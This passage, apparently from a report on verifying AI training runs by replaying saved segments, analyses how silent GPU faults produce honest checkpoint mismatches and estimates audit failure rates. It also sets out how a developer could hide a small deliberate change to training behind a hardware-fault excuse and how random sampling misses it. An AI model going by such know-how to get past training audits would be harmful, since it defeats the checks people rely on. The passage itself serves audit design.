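| Arun and colleagues | Require an exact match, with a fixed order of operations | Briefly mention "related faults" but count any company with a wrong result as dishonest |

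These procedures can accept or reject a result, but they have no separate verdict for an honest developer whose chip made a mistake.

### False alarms and excuses

An exact audit flags any replayed segment in which a fault changed the saved weights, even if the change made no difference to the model's behaviour. It would therefore reject some honest runs.

A tolerant audit would accept many of the same segments, because a small hardware error can look like an ordinary rounding difference. But an error that causes a loss spike could move the weights well beyond the limit.

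Auditors could raise the limit to tolerate such errors, but a higher limit would also let larger deliberate changes pass. No limit is obviously right, because the effects of faults vary so much. Tyagi and colleagues found that the damage depended strongly on which machine was faulty, where in the chip the fault was, and how sensitive the model was at the time. A limit based on a few defective chips might therefore be far too low for another.

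A developer who had secretly changed the training could also blame the mismatch on a faulty chip, and the absence of any error message would be consistent with that story. Shavit's proposal relies on deterrence. It assumes that developers will break the rules only if they expect to appear compliant, and a believable excuse makes that expectation more likely.

The problem is harder between rival governments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses repeating parts of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also includes partial re-execution among its methods. The first report warns that this requires access to code, which could become some of the most sensitive information a government has. Investigating a suspected fault could require even more access, including to the chip and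 the records of what it was computing.

### How often would an honest run fail?

Consider a training run that uses 50 million GPU-hours, such as 10,000 GPUs running for 5,000 hours, or about seven months. Lei and colleagues found 18 incidents of silent corruption in 35 million GPU-hours. At that rate, the run would have

50 million × 18 / 35 million ≈ 26 incidents.

Suppose the developer saves 5,000 segments of one hour each, every incident spoils a different segment, and the auditor repeats 100 segments chosen at random. Each spoiled segment has a 2% chance of being in the sample. The chance that the audit includes at least one is about

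1 − 0.98²⁶ = 41%.

An exact audit would therefore have about a 41% chance of finding a mismatch even if the developer had followed the rules perfectly.

The chance rises quickly if defective chips remain in use and keep making errors.

| Segments spoiled by each incident | Total spoiled segments | Chance that the audit finds at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 41% |
| 2 | 52 | 65% |
| 5 | 130 | 93% |
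| 10 | 260 | More than 99% |

Even one bad chip that caused one error a day for 30 days would spoil about 30 segments, and the audit would have a 45% chance of finding at least one.

These figures assume that every error stays in the final training record. When AEGIS confirmed a fault at ByteDance, the job returned to an earlier checkpoint, which would remove the affected segment from the record. A developer without such a detector would probably notice only the visible failures, which were three of the 18 incidents at ByteDance. Removing the same share of the 26 would leave about 21, for a 35% chance of a mismatch. The true chance could be higher, because AEGIS may have missed some errors.

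The auditor's chips can also fail. Repeating 100 of the 5,000 segments takes a million GPU-hours, so at the same rate the audit has about a 40% chance of at least one incident. Together with the 41% chance of finding an error in the original run, this gives about a 65% chance of at least one mismatch. If the audit hardware caused a mismatch, the auditor can usually resolve it by repeating the segment on other machines.

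Choosing segments by the size of their weight changes would make the sample more likely to include a fault that caused an unusually large update, but not one that left the update's size nearly normal.

### What one mismatch says about cheating

If accidental faults are this common, a single mismatch is weak evidence of cheating. If one developer in ten secretly altered one segment, an average run would contain 26 segments spoiled by faults and 0.1 altered on purpose, so a mismatch in a randomly chosen segment would be 260 times as likely to come from a fault as from cheating.

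Several mismatches are much stronger evidence of tampering than one. If faults had spoiled 26 segments, the chance of finding three or more of them in a sample of 100 would be about 1.5%. If a developer had altered 500 segments, the sample would contain about ten of them, far too many to explain as separate faults at the normal rate.

The developer might instead blame all ten mismatches on one persistently defective chip. But a chip that failed so often should be easier to identify and test than one that failed once, so the more mismatches the developer attributes to it, the more reasonable it is for the auditor to ask for evidence of the defect.

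Blaming hardware is therefore most useful to a developer who deliberately altered only one or a few segments. Random sampling is weak at catching such changes even if hardware never fails. An auditor who repeats 100 of 5,000 segments has a 98% chance of missing a single altered one. Faults matter more when the auditor repeats most of the training or is good at choosing suspicious segments, because the auditor is then more likely to find the change and have to decide what caused it.

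### Repeating the segment

An auditor who finds a mismatch would naturally repeat the segment on several machines. If the software is deterministic and healthy machines of the same type all produce the same bits, but the recorded checkpoint differs, then the declared data and code don't lead from the first checkpoint to the second when the hardware works correctly.

The machines should be as independent as possible. Arun and colleagues warn that companies using the same data centre could be affected by related faults. *ReplayAudit* also mentions Hawkeye, a 2026 method that exactly reproduces NVIDIA GPU matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor. A referee could use it to check one disputed multiplication without relying on another GPU.

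Repeating the work on healthy machines shows that the record is wrong but not why. A hardware fault, a software bug, undeclared data and a deliberate change to the weights can all produce a checkpoint that doesn't match. The auditor can look for clues in the size and location of the difference, but a small difference doesn't prove that the cause was innocent, because a deliberate change can also be small.

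If repeating the segment on the original chip reproduces the recorded checkpoint bit for bit, while healthy chips produce a different one, a hardware fault is by far the best explanation. A permanent fault that always causes the same error could produce this result.

Hardware defects that silently corrupt data usually cause errors only under certain conditions, as Ma and colleagues note. The original chip could therefore have caused the mismatch even if it computes correctly during the replay, and a developer who truthfully reports a fault might be unable to reproduce it.

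### Keeping the chip and the records

A developer who suspects a chip is faulty should keep it for later tests. If the developer scraps it, returns it to the manufacturer or loses track of it, the auditor can't check the claim that it was faulty. Shavit's proposed inspections include matching a chip's serial number to a register of owners and looking for signs of physical tampering. These checks would also help to show that the developer had handed over the right chip and hadn't damaged it deliberately.

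Finding a defective chip doesn't explain a mismatch by itself, because that chip may not have worked on the mismatched segment. The developer also needs records of which chip did which part of the work.

Fault logs that the developer commits to before the auditor chooses any segments would be much stronger evidence than a fault report written after the auditor finds a mismatch. Shavit suggests that developers commit to their data and settings before training, with the chips storing a hash as proof of the timing. Developers could do the same with each day's alarms, repairs and chip replacements.

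An empty log shows only that no monitoring system raised an alarm. The hardware may still have been faulty, because a silent fault may leave nothing to log.

The auditor needs other records just to repeat the training correctly. Engineers may return to an earlier checkpoint, skip some data after a loss spike, or continue with fewer GPUs after removing a bad machine. Each of these actions alters the later weights, so an honest developer who doesn't record them will fail the audit even if the segment had no hardware errors.

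Recording skipped updates can make some faults harmless to an audit. Suppose a chip produces a NaN and the training program skips that update. A replay on healthy hardware wouldn't produce the NaN, so it would perform the update and end with different weights. If the log shows which update the program skipped, the auditor can skip it too and may get an exact match. This doesn't work when a fault put a wrong number into the weights, unless the developer saved that number.

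More frequent checkpoints would make mismatches easier to investigate, because a small error may affect nearly every weight within a thousand steps. After one step, the difference might still be limited to one layer or form a regular pattern, which would suggest a defective circuit.

However, saving more checkpoints takes a lot of storage. Arun and colleagues estimate that for a model with 8 billion parameters, the weights from 20 checkpoints would take a few hundred gigabytes, and those from 100 would take a few terabytes. Hashes take far less space, but they show only whether two sets of weights differ, so an auditor needs the weights themselves to see where they differ and by how much.

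### Catching errors before they enter the record

The most effective way to reduce honest mismatches is to catch errors during training and repeat the faulty step, as Altenbernd and colleagues did in their experiments. In deterministic training, a correct repeat would produce the same bits as the auditor's replay. If a detector caught nine out of ten of the 26 incidents early enough to remove their effects, two or three spoiled segments would remain, and the chance that the audit found one would fall from 41% to about 5%.

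An auditor could require developers to run a detector for hardware faults and commit to its results as training proceeds. A developer who later blamed a hardware fault would be less believable, because they would have to explain why the detector hadn't caught it. But the claim could still be true, because even a good detector can miss faults. The developer also controls the detector, so the auditor would need assurance that it was running and that the developer hadn't removed any alarms from the log.

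Even with good records, some mismatches will have no clear cause. An auditor can still require the developer to retrain from the last checkpoint before the mismatch, which is the same remedy whether the cause was a fault or deliberate interference. If the mismatch is in segment 4,500 of 5,000 and the auditor finds it after training ends, the developer has to repeat about 10% of the run, or 5 million GPU-hours. If the auditor checks segments during training and finds the mismatch a day later, the developer has to repeat about 250,000 GPU-hours.
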